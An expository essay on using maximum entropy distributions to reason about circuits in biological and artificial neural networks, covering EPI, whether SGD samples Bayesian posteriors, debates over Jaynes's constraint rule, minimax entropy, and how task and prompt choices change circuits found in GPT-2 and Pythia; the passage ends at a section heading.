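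The property consists of one or more numbers measured on the circuit's activity, each with a required mean and variance. With only a required mean, a distribution could average 75% accuracy by giving half its probability to circuits that always succeed and half to circuits that guess between two options. Fixing the variance keeps most circuits near the target.

In theory, the solution has the Gibbs form. For a circuit without random noise, the density of the parameters z is proportional to

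exp(η₁ f(z) + η₂ (f(z) − μ)²)

where f(z) is the measured number, μ is its required mean, and η₁ and η₂ are the multipliers. In practice it is very hard to find the right multipliers and then draw samples when there are many parameters.

EPI therefore trains a neural network, called a normalizing flow, to produce the samples. The network transforms random numbers from a normal distribution into parameter settings through a series of reversible steps, so the researcher can calculate the probability density of any setting it produces. A normalizing flow can represent distributions that are curved or have several separate peaks.

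Training then has to make the entropy H as large as possible while meeting the constraints. EPI does this by minimising

−H + η·R + (c/2)‖R‖²

where R lists the gaps between the current means and variances and the required ones. The penalty c starts small, which lets the distribution spread out. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers η, and it tends to increase c if the gaps are not shrinking fast enough. Several rounds may end with a distribution that meets every constraint within statistical error, and the researchers keep the one with the highest entropy.

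Bittner and colleagues first demonstrate EPI on a model of five neurons from the circuit that controls a crab's stomach. This circuit is a good comparison for an artificial network because biologists know all its wiring but still struggle to explain how its parameters determine its rhythms. Two of the neurons produce a fast rhythm, two produce a slow one, and a hub neuron connects to both pairs. The researchers required the hub to fire at an average of 0.55 Hz, between the two rhythms, with a standard deviation of 0.025 Hz. They let two parameters vary, the strengths of the electrical connections and of the inhibitory connections onto the hub.

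The resulting distribution forms a ridge along which the two strengths change together and the hub keeps firing at about the same rate. The same amount of change across the ridge moves the hub's firing rate away from its target. A researcher who found only the best single setting would not learn which combinations of changes the circuit tolerates.

### Comparison with rival methods

To test how well EPI works with more parameters, the researchers applied it to artificial networks with four parameters per neuron that should briefly amplify an input and then settle down. They compared EPI with two other methods. The first draws parameter settings, simulates each network and keeps the settings whose results are close enough to the target. The second, SNPE, trains a neural network on many simulations to infer which parameters could have caused a given result, and it requires an explicit prior.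 *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) presents SNPE as a tool for Bayesian inference.

EPI was faster and worked with more parameters than either of the other methods. At 50 neurons, or 200 parameters, it also needed the fewest simulations. At 100 neurons, SNPE reached the target in only one run, even with ten times as many simulations per round. Bittner and colleagues attribute the difference to EPI's use of gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the property. The other methods use only the results of simulations.

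The comparison somewhat favours EPI because a method counted as successful when the average result of its sampled networks came close to a chosen target, and only EPI directly enforces that average. SNPE instead looks for parameters that could have produced a given observation.

EPI's reliance on gradients is also its main limitation. The researchers could not use it for another rhythm of the crab's stomach because the simulations were too long and some relevant measurements, such as the duration of a burst of firing, do not have usable gradients. Gonçalves and colleagues mapped the parameter settings that produce this rhythm with SNPE, which does not need gradients. Accuracy on a language task has a similar problem because it jumps when an answer changes from wrong to right, but an analyst could use the logit difference instead.

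### Two ways to switch tasks

EPI's most interesting result comes from a model of the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain. In an experiment by Duan and colleagues, rats received a cue at the start of each trial, waited, and then saw a light on one side. Depending on the cue, they had to turn towards the light (the "Pro" task) or away from it (the "Anti" task). The model has four groups of neurons, one for each task on each side of the brain, and four connection strengths. Bittner and colleagues required an average accuracy of 75% on each task, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points.

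The distribution was sharply bent, and its two arms corresponded to two regimes. In the first, the circuit depends on a finely tuned representation of which task it is doing, so changing the connections in either direction along the most sensitive combination lowers Anti accuracy. In the second, the same kind of change in one direction improves both tasks. Both regimes meet the constraints, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

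A further experiment distinguished the two regimes. Duan and colleagues had silenced the superior colliculus during the waiting period, and the rats made 7% more errors on Anti trials but no more on Pro trials. To imitate this, the researchers reduced the activity of the simulated neurons by 67.5%, which brought the average increase in Anti errors closest to 7%. Only circuits in the first regime then made more Anti errors, as the rats had.

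This kind of use would matter most for interpretability. The distribution revealed an alternative the original behaviour allowed, and the researchers could then look for an experiment to test it. But the evidence against the second regime is not conclusive. Nobody measured how strongly the real neurons were silenced in terms the model could use. When the researchers reduced activity by 85% instead, both regimes made many more Anti errors. They had also chosen the 67.5% figure by averaging over circuits from both regimes, including the one the experiment then counted against.

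The distribution made these comparisons much easier. After training, drawing circuits from it was over 20,000 times faster than testing random connection strengths and keeping those that worked.

### What the researchers had to choose

In each of these studies, the researchers based the variance on their idea of the behaviour, not on data. In the superior colliculus model, they chose it to exclude both random and perfect performance. In the networks that amplify an input, they made it small enough that few samples would break the conditions for stability. In a model of the visual cortex, they wanted some circuits whose activity fluctuated by about 5 Hz and others by about 10 Hz, so they chose a variance that kept the two groups from overlapping.

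These are sensible decisions, but they affect the answer. A larger variance allows circuits further from the target, and if one regime contains more of these circuits than another, its share of the probability will grow. Each regime's share therefore depends partly on how loosely the researcher defined the behaviour.

The maximum entropy distribution also depends on the reference measure, which is easy to overlook. Bittner and colleagues note that EPI implies a uniform prior, though researchers can change this. With too few constraints, the entropy can grow without limit unless the parameters are bounded. In the superior colliculus model, each connection strength had to lie between −5 and 5. In the visual cortex model, two of the four parameters had almost no effect on the required property, so the distribution spread widely across their allowed range of 0 to 0.5. Doubling that range would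 have spread the distribution further without any new evidence.

### Does training sample from such a distribution?

An analyst of a closed model wants to learn about a trained network, so a maximum entropy distribution over weights is a good guide only if training tends to produce networks that have high probability under it.

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, which repeatedly calculates the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The random choice of batch makes the steps noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that if the step size stays constant, the weights end up moving around near a minimum, and that with suitable settings their distribution approximates a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic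 Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the distribution would match a Gibbs distribution exactly only if the noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space.

According to *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the noise in stochastic gradient descent is weaker in flatter valleys of the loss. As training moves into flatter regions, the noise fades and the weights stop crossing between valleys. The final network then depends partly on where the weights were when this happened, whereas a sampler from the Gibbs distribution would keep moving between valleys until its position no longer depended on where it started.

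The match could still be good enough in practice. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* on tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each one when it got every training example right. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test examples. For comparison, they estimated how likely each function would be if they instead drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data.

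The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. Some functions were hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely than others under random drawing, and SGD mostly found the likely ones. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture explains why trained networks do well on new examples more than SGD does. Their estimates of the random-drawing probabilities rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

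Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided that approximation by using networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Such a network has a finite number of weight settings, so each can have equal probability. The uniform distribution over the settings that fit all the training data is then exactly the maximum entropy distribution over those settings.

There are still far too many settings to list, since the smallest network had about 76,000 weights. The researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, and it keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It usually rejects moves towards combinations estimated to be common, so it also reaches the rare ones.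 When it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions. Some runs took about three weeks.

The table shows results for the basic network on images of handwritten digits. "Typical setting" means the test accuracy shared by the largest number of settings that fit the training data.

| Training examples | Typical setting | Gradient descent | Gap |
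|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap shrinks as the data grows, and they think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. One study drew random weights with at most 32 training examples and found that SGD did much better. Another used far more data and found that typical settings did about as well as SGD. In the new experiments, all six combinations of network and dataset had a smaller gap at 600 examples than at 30, although the gap for SGD grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of them.

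The remaining gap matters more than the trend to an analyst who wants to use maximum entropy. The number of settings falls off very quickly on either side of the typical accuracy, so a random draw would almost never be 13 points better than typical. At 600 examples, gradient descent still finds networks that are extraordinarily rare under the maximum entropy distribution. The gap may be negligible for large language models, which train on vastly more data, but Pakman and colleagues say their experiments are not meant to model training at that scale.

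Scherlis and Belrose also tried to measure volumes in a real language model, Pythia 31M, which has 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights and moved in random directions until the model's predictions changed by a set amount. From these distances, they estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would fall in that region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Simple versions of this method can be wrong by a factor with millions of digits, because a few rare directions account for most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose improved the method by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

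They also found that a network deliberately trained to do badly on some held-out images occupied a smaller volume than a normal one, which fits the idea that training favours large regions. But they think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the posterior correctly predicts how often training ends up in each region but not where in the region it stops.

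Even this weaker version is hard to check with such measurements, because they cover only the part of weight space reachable in a straight line from the trained network without changing its behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a kind of solution can have a large total volume even if each of its regions is small, as long as it has many.

Most of this research compares the functions that training and sampling produce. An analyst who has already fixed the behaviour also needs to know how training selects among networks that compute the same function. This is known for the two-weight network. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) studies almost the same example, with a loss that depends only on the product of two weights.

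If gradient descent uses all the data at every step and the steps are very small, u² − v² stays constant during training. A network that starts at u = 2 and v = 0 therefore ends at about u = 2.06 and v = 0.49. With SGD, u² − v² shrinks towards zero, as long as noise in the data keeps the gradients of different examples pointing in different directions. On the curve uv = 1, this leads to u = v = 1 from any starting point with positive weights. With equal random noise added in every direction instead, the weights wander along the curve without settling. A sampler based on a flat measure should behave this way, because the density 1/u has an infinite integral when u is unbounded.

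SGD thus ends at a single point, while the maximum entropy distributions spread u over the whole range from 0.1 to 10. All of them give the same network outputs. Ziyin and colleagues show that every network that uses ReLU has the same rescaling symmetry, and that it often appears in the attention layers of language models, so this difference is unlikely to be limited to toy examples.

An analyst could avoid the need for a reference measure over weights by training several networks from different random starts and looking inside each one. The share of networks that contain a given mechanism would then reflect how training works. This is practical for small networks, but very few organisations could afford to do it for a large language model, and outsiders rarely know enough about how a closed model was trained to repeat the process.

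## Turning observations into constraints

The maximum entropy principle takes constraints on probabilities as its input. An investigator who has data instead, such as a record of die throws or a network's outputs on test sentences, needs a rule for turning the data into constraints. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996) describes the usual rule, which sets the expectation of a quantity equal to its observed average. If the throws of a die averaged 4.5, the probabilities must give an expected throw of 4.5.

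This goes beyond the data, because the average describes throws that have already happened, while the expectation is computed from the probabilities she is about to assign. Ariel Caticha, a physicist who defends entropy methods in general, warns in *Entropic Inference* (2012) that sample averages are experimental data and expected values are not.

### Twenty throws that average 4.5

Suppose somebody throws a die 20 times and reports only the total, which is 90. The usual rule sets the expectation equal to the observed average, 4.5, and the maximum entropy distribution then gives a 6 a probability of 0.347, regardless of the number of throws. But even if the expectation really is 4.5, the average of 20 throws will typically miss it by about 0.34. A fair die reaches a total of 90 or more in about one of every 200 sets of 20 throws. That is rare, but most dice are close to fair, so this one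 may be too.

Her conclusion should depend on what she believed about the die beforehand and on which throw she is asking about. Porta Mana (2017) emphasises the second point in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*. The table gives the probability of a 6 for one of the 20 throws already made and for the next throw.

| Assumption | A past throw | The next throw |
|---|---|---|
| The expectation is 4.5 (maximum entropy) | 0.347 | 0.347 |
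| The die is fair, and 20 throws totalled 90 | 0.341 | 0.167 |
| Every loading was equally likely, and 20 throws totalled 90 | 0.325 | 0.288 |

In the second row, all sequences of 20 throws are equally likely until she learns the total. Among the sequences that total 90, any given throw is a 6 in 34.1% of cases. The die is still fair, so the probability that the next throw is a 6 is one sixth.

The third row starts from a uniform distribution over all possible sets of face probabilities. Under this prior, the 603 sets of face counts that give 20 throws a total of 90 are equally likely. They contain 6.5 sixes on average, so Bayes's rule gives a probability of (6.5 + 1)/(20 + 6), or 0.288, that the next throw is a six.

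Maximum entropy therefore describes the past throws here fairly well but predicts the next one poorly. With very small samples, its results can be absurd. In Porta Mana's example, two rolls average 5, so neither can have been a 1, yet maximum entropy gives a 1 a positive probability. If the two rolls average 6, the usual rule makes it certain that the third will also be a 6, because no other distribution has an expectation of 6. Porta Mana would still give each face a probability of about one sixth.

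Many derivations of maximum entropy, including Van Campenhout and Cover's theorem, concern a past throw, for which counting sequences is enough. Predicting the next throw also requires an assumption about how past throws relate to future ones.

### Jaynes's justification and some other rules

Jaynes used a likelihood argument to defend the usual rule of setting the expectation of f equal to its observed average f̄. He asked which λ makes the data most probable under the Gibbs distributions p_i = e^(λf_i)/Z. For n independent throws, the log of the data's probability is n(λf̄ − log Z). The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expectation of f, so the maximum lies exactly where the expectation equals f̄.

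Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification of the rule is unsatisfactory. Caticha, in a separate diagnosis, calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong". The first mistake is to ignore the prior probability of λ. Including it gives, for the most probable λ,

expectation = f̄ + (1/n) × d log p(λ)/dλ

Suppose the analyst thinks the die is probably close to fair and expresses this as a normal prior for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. After 20 throws that average 4.5, the most probable expectation is 4.19, and the probability of a 6 is 0.283. After 2,000 throws with the same average, the probability of a 6 is 0.346, so the prior has almost no effect.

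The second mistake is to assume that f is the right quantity to constrain, and more data will not correct it. The full record of throws also gives the average of their squares, their cubes and every other function of them. Caticha argues that data alone can't determine which of these averages should become constraints. For a die, five suitable averages fix all six probabilities at the observed frequencies, so an analyst who constrained every average would give zero probability to any face that had not yet come up.

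Uffink points out that other constraint rules can lead to very different probabilities. The analyst might require only that the expectation lie within two standard errors of 4.5, between about 3.82 and 5.18. The maximum entropy distribution then has an expectation at the lower end of this range, the end closest to a fair die's 3.5, and the probability of a 6 falls to 0.216. If she widens the range to three standard errors, it includes 3.5, and the probability of a 6 is one sixth.

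Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), whose paper shares its title with Somazzi's *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, describe the uncertain expectation by a probability distribution instead of choosing one value within the range. They calculate the maximum entropy answer for each possible value and report the resulting spread. For the 20 throws, the two-standard-error range corresponds to probabilities of a 6 between 0.22 and 0.54. Jaynes had mentioned a similar method but dismissed it as ad hoc. He preferred to add a constraint on the variance of the estimated average. Cheeseman and Stutz object that the die's probabilities shouldn't be constrained this way, because the variance of an estimate is not a property of those probabilities.

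Their rule seems clearly better than pretending that 20 throws are 20,000. It still assumes that the average is the only thing worth constraining.

### The conflict with Bayesian updating

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that Jaynes's principle conflicts with ordinary probability theory. Teddy Seidenfeld and Uffink later examined the same problem using a three-sided die numbered 1 to 3.

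An analyst who knows nothing about this die gives each face one third. She also knows that its expectation has some value r, and that if she learned r she would apply maximum entropy. The probability of a 2 would then be

p₂ = (√(4 − 3(r − 2)²) − 1) / 3

This probability equals one third when r is 2 and is smaller for every other r. If r is 2.5, it is 0.268. By the rules of probability, her present probability of a 2 should be the average of the values she might have after learning r. If she considers all values of r from 1 to 3 equally likely, that average is 0.236. It can equal one third only if she is already certain that r is 2, which would be strange given that she knows nothing about the die.

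Caticha replies that the second calculation does not describe complete ignorance, because it singles out the number of spots as the relevant quantity. Relabelling the faces shows this, because if the analyst adds one spot to faces 1 and 2 and turns 3 into 1, the same reasoning makes the die biased against a different face. An analyst who knows that the expected number of spots matters already knows something about the die, even without knowing the value.

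This explains the asymmetry but does not fully remove the problem. Caticha also recommends imposing a constraint when the analyst learns an expectation without knowing whether it is relevant. So an analyst who knows nothing today, but will learn r tomorrow, should still expect her probability of a 2 to fall.

P. M. Williams replied differently in 1980, by showing that Bayesian updating is a special case of minimising relative entropy. If the analyst learns that an event A has happened, the constraint is that A has probability 1. The distribution closest to her prior then gives zero probability to every outcome outside A and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining outcomes, as Bayesian conditioning does. On this view, the two methods cannot conflict when the information is that some event occurred.

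This is why Uffink regards the constraint rule as crucial to the dispute. "Twenty throws totalled 90" is an event, so the analyst can list all sequences of 21 throws and give probability 1 to those whose first 20 total 90. If all sequences started out equally likely, minimising relative entropy then gives the second row of the table, which agrees with Bayes. If she instead turns the report into an expectation of 4.5 for a single throw, she gets the first row. Both calculations use the same data and entropy formula, so the conflict with Bayes comes from the choice of constraint rule. Similarly, rejecting a bad circuit in the four-circuit example made the perfect ones less probable because the expectation constraint stayed fixed when the evidence had changed.

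A disagreement about priors can remain even when data are unlimited. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, imagine a three-sided die from a novelty shop that a friend has thrown many times, with an average of 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. But any probabilities with this mean have the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 1/2. If every t is equally likely, the average probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They find this more appealing because the probability of a 2 could be as high as 1, while neither of the others can exceed 1/2.

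A published reply, *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle*, argues that results from information theory give the answer of one third a stronger objective basis than Neapolitan and Jiang's answer has. The counting argument supports one third if all sequences of throws are equally likely. Neapolitan and Jiang instead start by treating all loadings of the die as equally likely, which is at least as reasonable for a die sold in a novelty shop.

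### When the two methods agree

Porta Mana's reconciliation begins with exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the throws doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that anyone who assumes this for an unlimited series of throws must reason as if the die had unknown long-run frequencies q, with a prior over q that the theorem does not specify.

Maximum entropy appears if the prior is roughly proportional to e^(−L·D(q‖r)), where r is a reference distribution, such as that of a fair die, and L measures how strongly the analyst expects q to be close to r. If N throws have frequencies f, Bayes's rule gives each combination of f and q a weight of about

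e^(−N·D(f‖q) − L·D(q‖r))

When N is much larger than L, the first term dominates and forces q to match the observed frequencies. Since the analyst knows only that these frequencies have the reported average, the second term selects the frequencies closest to r among all those with that average, which gives the maximum entropy distribution.

When L is much larger than N, the second term dominates, so the prediction stays at r and the reported average has almost no effect, as with the die known to be fair. If L is zero, the prior is flat, as in the third row of the table, and even unlimited data do not lead to maximum entropy.

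L must therefore be large, N must be much larger than L, and there must be many more observations than possible outcomes. Porta Mana says the approximation is not meaningful when the outcomes greatly outnumber the observations, which would rule it out for most lists of circuits. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) reaches a similar view, treating maximum entropy as a special case of Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high entropy.

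This account explains when the usual rule is safe and offers a better calculation when it isn't. It also gives the principle a lesser status, because an analyst need not hold the required prior. Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all". His earlier numerical study, *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009), finds that the Bayesian answers often have higher entropy than the maximum entropy answer, and so commit the analyst to less by Jaynes's own measure, because they do not have to make the expectation equal the average.

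A second derivation of the Gibbs distribution assumes that the observed average is all one needs to predict the next throw. Under that assumption, another average from the same throws would be irrelevant to the prediction. Porta Mana rejects this as an interpretation of maximum entropy because people who use the method do add constraints when they learn more.

### Finding a missing constraint

Jaynes also expected to add constraints, since he took a failed prediction as a sign that one was missing. He tried this on 20,000 throws of a die recorded by the astronomer Rudolf Wolf. The average was 3.598. With that as the only constraint, maximum entropy predicts about 3,384 fours, but Wolf counted 2,841. Threes were also rarer than predicted. Since 3 and 4 are on opposite faces, Jaynes suggested that the die was slightly too long in that direction, which would make it less likely to land on either.

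Adding the combined frequency of 3 and 4 as a second constraint lowers the predicted number of fours to 2,915. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the misfit between predicted and observed counts, falls from 199 to 9.4. Chance alone would produce a misfit at least that large about 2.5% of the time, so the die may have another small imperfection.

The method worked well here because Jaynes knew something about how people make dice. The failed prediction showed that a constraint was missing, and the pattern of errors suggested where to look, but Jaynes supplied the physical explanation. A different analyst could have fitted the counts with a meaningless function of the faces. A successful prediction shows only that the constraints are good enough for the quantities somebody checked.

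Caticha makes a similar point about physics. The expected energy of a gas is enough to predict whether it will be in thermal equilibrium with another system, but almost useless for predicting where a particular molecule is. Constraints are complete only for a given question. Cheeseman and Stutz likewise warn that we have no good reason to believe the predictions unless we have grounds for thinking the constraints are complete.

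### Minimax entropy

In 1997, while modelling image textures, Song Chun Zhu, Ying Nian Wu and David Mumford proposed a way to choose constraints by calculation, called minimax entropy. The analyst finds the maximum entropy distribution for each possible set of constraints, then keeps the set whose distribution has the lowest entropy.

It may seem odd to maximise entropy and then minimise it, but the second step measures how well the model fits. Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the derivation in *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*. The distance from the data's distribution to the model's is the relative entropy

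D(P_data‖P_model) = −⟨log P_model⟩ − S_data

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data and S_data is the entropy of the data. The first term is the model's expected logarithmic loss. As in the forecasting game against Nature, it equals the model's own entropy, because the data have the averages that the model requires. Therefore

D(P_data‖P_model) = S_model − S_data

The entropy of the data does not depend on the analyst's choice of constraints, so the model with the lowest entropy is the closest to the data.

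For Wolf's die, the average alone gives a distribution with an entropy of 1.790, while the combined frequency of 3 and 4 alone gives 1.787. If the analyst could keep only one, they would use minimax entropy to choose the frequency of 3 and 4, although most people would probably think of the average first.

The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) calls the principle "compelling but intractable in general". The analyst has to solve a maximum entropy problem for every set of constraints, and the number of sets grows enormously with the number of candidate constraints.

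Lynn and colleagues found a case they could solve exactly. Their data came from 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, recorded while the animal ran through a virtual environment. The recording lasted 39 minutes at 30 frames per second, or about 70,000 frames, and each neuron counted as either active or silent in each frame. The neurons form about 1.1 million pairs, too many for all their correlations to serve as reliable constraints.

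The researchers therefore fixed how often each neuron was active and added only correlations that form a tree, a network that links all the neurons without any loops. The number of possible trees has more than 4,700 digits. But each link in a tree lowers the model's entropy by exactly the mutual information between its two neurons, which is how much knowing the state of one tells us about the state of the other, so the best tree has the largest total mutual information. A simple algorithm finds it by starting from one neuron and repeatedly adding the link with the most mutual information between a neuron in the tree and one not yet in it.

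The best tree used 1,484 correlations, about 0.1% of the total. It reduced the uncertainty about the neurons' joint activity by 14.4% compared with a model that treats them as independent. That was more than 50 times the reduction from a random tree and more than twice that from a tree that linked neurons by physical distance.

Real neurons are sometimes active or silent together in far greater numbers than independent neurons would be. The best tree also predicted most of this synchrony, although the researchers had not built it in, while a random tree predicted almost none. In Jaynes's terms, the independent model's failure showed that constraints were missing, and minimax entropy was a way to find some good ones.

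The best tree still underestimated weak and negative correlations, which the vast majority of neuron pairs have. The researchers could compare trees without knowing the entropy of the neurons' real activity, but they would need it to calculate how far the best tree was from the true distribution, and 70,000 frames are far too few to estimate it for 1,485 neurons.

Later work has widened the search for constraints. *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (2024) applies the principle to networks of correlations that contain loops, and *Minimax entropy* (2025) states it for features in general. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) compares projections, which combine the activity of many neurons into a few numbers. It acknowledges that progress requires limiting the search to certain classes of constraints.

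### What the analyst still has to choose

Researchers have to choose the pool of candidate constraints. Lynn and colleagues considered only correlations between pairs of neurons, so their method could not have selected a pattern involving three neurons, however informative. They also required the chosen correlations to form a tree because that makes the problem solvable, but real neurons may interact in loops.

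The analyst must also decide how many constraints to keep. Adding a constraint cannot raise the maximum entropy, so a rule that only minimises entropy will keep adding them until the model reproduces the sample, including patterns that arose by chance. A tree avoids this by fixing the number of constraints in advance.

Under the minimum description length principle, an analyst keeps a constraint only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to state the constraint's value. In a common version, that length is half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 4.95 nats for Wolf's 20,000 throws. With the frequency of 3 and 4 already in the model, adding the average shortens the description of the data by about 31 nats. Any further constraint would shorten it by at most about 4.7 nats, so the analyst would stop at Jaynes's two constraints. Another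 common method keeps adding constraints only while they improve predictions on data held back from the fitting. Both methods determine how many constraints to keep, but they need an existing pool of candidates.

Minimax entropy also requires a sample from the distribution the analyst wants to model. Lynn and colleagues had 70,000 frames of neural activity, and Wolf had 20,000 throws. In the four-circuit example, the analyst has measured each circuit's performance but has no sample of correct circuits whose averages a model could match.

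## Why the constraints are arbitrary for a large model

Someone studying a die has a limited record of throws, but an analyst of a language model can run it on any sentence, ablate any part of it and measure the result however she likes, so she never runs out of facts that could serve as constraints. Before she can list the circuits that match the model's behaviour, she has to decide which inputs count, what to measure, how to ablate the rest of the network and how much error to accept. Experiments show that each of these decisions can change the list, and with it the maximum entropy distribution.

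### Where a task begins and ends

Researchers who study IOI don't all use the same sentences. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method ACDC, used 50 examples of a single template for IOI. Chen and colleagues used 15 templates, and repeated the first name in half of their sentences and the second name in the other half. The answer is the name that isn't repeated, so it is the first name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

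The three-edge circuit looks indispensable only when the sentences mix name orders. When Chen and colleagues removed its edges from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about chance. New searches without the three edges also fell short on the mixed sentences. But when the researchers treated each name order as a separate task, the searches succeeded, finding circuits that used less than 3.5% of the network's edges.

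An analyst who defines the behaviour as IOI in both orders would therefore think a matching circuit very likely contains at least one of the three edges. If she defined it as IOI in one order, she would know of good circuits that contain none of them.

Using a single order also makes the task easier. If every sentence repeats the second name, a circuit can get every answer right by choosing the first name, without detecting any repetition. The circuits that avoid the three edges may work this way, but adding sentences in the other order would rule out any that do.

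GPT-2 itself seems to process the two name orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and did not clearly divide further by the wording of the template.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes letting such differences define the task. The researchers first wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits transferred in only 43 pairs, meaning that each worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Only one transferred in 86 pairs,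 and neither did in 7. For IOI, both transferred in just 3 of 21 pairs.

Their method therefore scores every edge on every example before the search, groups the examples that rely on similar edges, and finds one circuit for each group. For GPT-2, on a dataset that combined IOI with copying sequences, this produced seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than a random split.

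Grouping improves on assuming that a human label corresponds to one mechanism, but it replaces one choice with several. The researchers had to choose how to score edges, how to measure similarity and how many groups to allow. When they mixed different tasks, they used a statistical criterion to set the number of groups. Within a single task, the same criterion split the data too finely, so they used the number of variants they had written. The method also can't create a group for a kind of sentence that isn't in the dataset.

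### The words in the prompts

Even with the task fixed, the analyst has to choose particular words for the prompts. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast, deterministic method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients and keeps the top k edges. They changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, and got different circuits. The overlap between these circuits fell as k increased.

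EAP's circuits performed rather poorly on IOI, so this result could reflect a weak method more than anything about GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a better test because it used ACDC and its circuits kept most of the models' accuracy. The paper sorted words by their frequency in the training data, then repeated each circuit search with newly sampled words of similar frequency.

| Model | Overlap, words of similar frequency | Overlap, words of different frequency |
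|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Word frequency made a small difference in every model, but drawing new words of the same kind made a much larger difference. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on equivalent data agreed on well under half of the edges that either search selected.

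The researchers found no reliable evidence that these circuits compute different things, so the differences between them may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the model copies a sequence, but they should matter to someone who wants a probability for each edge. The choice of words can also determine whether a circuit meets an accuracy requirement. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common words averaged 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words averaged 92.1% on common ones. An analyst who required 80% accuracy on rarer words would reject a common-word circuit with average accuracy.

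Claims about whole attention heads may hold up better. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a method that looks for heads specific to a task without using IOI as its target. It found seven heads specific to IOI, six of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Seven heads picked at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would include one or two of the 26.

### What counts as a match

The analyst must also choose how to compare a circuit's output with the full model's. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two losses. The task loss depends only on how well the circuit picks the right name. The full-distribution loss compares the circuit's probability for every word in the vocabulary with the model's.

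The two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.064 with the task loss and 0.340 with the full-distribution loss. Across all the runs with the task loss, 644 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 35 of those appeared in every circuit. With the full-distribution loss, 226 of 787 did. The pattern was similar for a task about Python documentation, where the lowest overlap was 0.109 with the task loss and 0.344 with the full-distribution loss.

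A more demanding comparison naturally leaves less room for variety. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full-distribution loss keeps edges that help match the rest of the model's output and have little to do with IOI. If so, the circuits agree partly because the loss measures more than performance on the task. The circuits from the full-distribution loss were also slightly less accurate at IOI (97.0% on average, against 98.7%), so they are not simply better versions of the others.

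Both losses are reasonable, since the behaviour can be defined either as scoring "Mary" above "John" or as everything the model predicts after an IOI sentence. But an edge that appears in nearly every circuit under one definition may be rare under the other.

The threshold for success can matter just as much. In a pilot for the experiment on capital cities, Yavuz planned to count a set of neurons as effective if ablating it removed at least half of the right answer's lead. None of the 4,096 subsets of the twelve-neuron group met this threshold, so maximum entropy would have had nothing to distribute probability over. Yavuz then required half the effect of ablating the whole group, which many subsets achieved. Yavuz reports the change openly, and relative thresholds are sensible for comparing parts of a group, but nothing about the behaviour made either threshold the right one.

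### What replaces the missing activations

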